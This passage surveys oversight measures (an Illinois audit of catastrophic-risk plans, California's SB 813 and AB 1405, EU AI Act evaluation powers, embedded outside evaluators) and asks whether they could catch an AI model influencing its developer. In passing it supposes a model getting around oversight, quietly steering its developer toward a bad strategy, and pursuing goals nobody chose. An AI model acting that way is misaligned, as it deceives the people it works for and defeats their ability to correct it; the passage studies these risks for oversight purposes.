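The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is the part of the audit most relevant to AI direction, but a model that quietly steered its developer toward a bad strategy would probably not meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

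Other parts of the law could help more. From 2027, a privately held developer must tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of it, and who has owned that much in the previous five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them every month on what has happened with their reports. An employee might be the first to report that a firm had followed a model's forecasts instead of its board's decision.

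According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. In a press release, the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The laws may make it easier to find a competent inspector, but they don't require any company to admit one.

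The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, or the Commission suspects a risk on a very large scale, it can evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It could use this power to check whether a model has goals that nobody chose, but the power covers the model, not the provider's board minutes or takeover plans.

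AI developers have also offered access voluntarily. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are there every week could sample decisions at random and plant mistakes without warning, which would be hard in an annual audit. How much they learn will depend on what the companies let them see. If they can examine the models but not the board's papers, they might find a goal that nobody chose, but they couldn't tell whether it had ever changed a decision.
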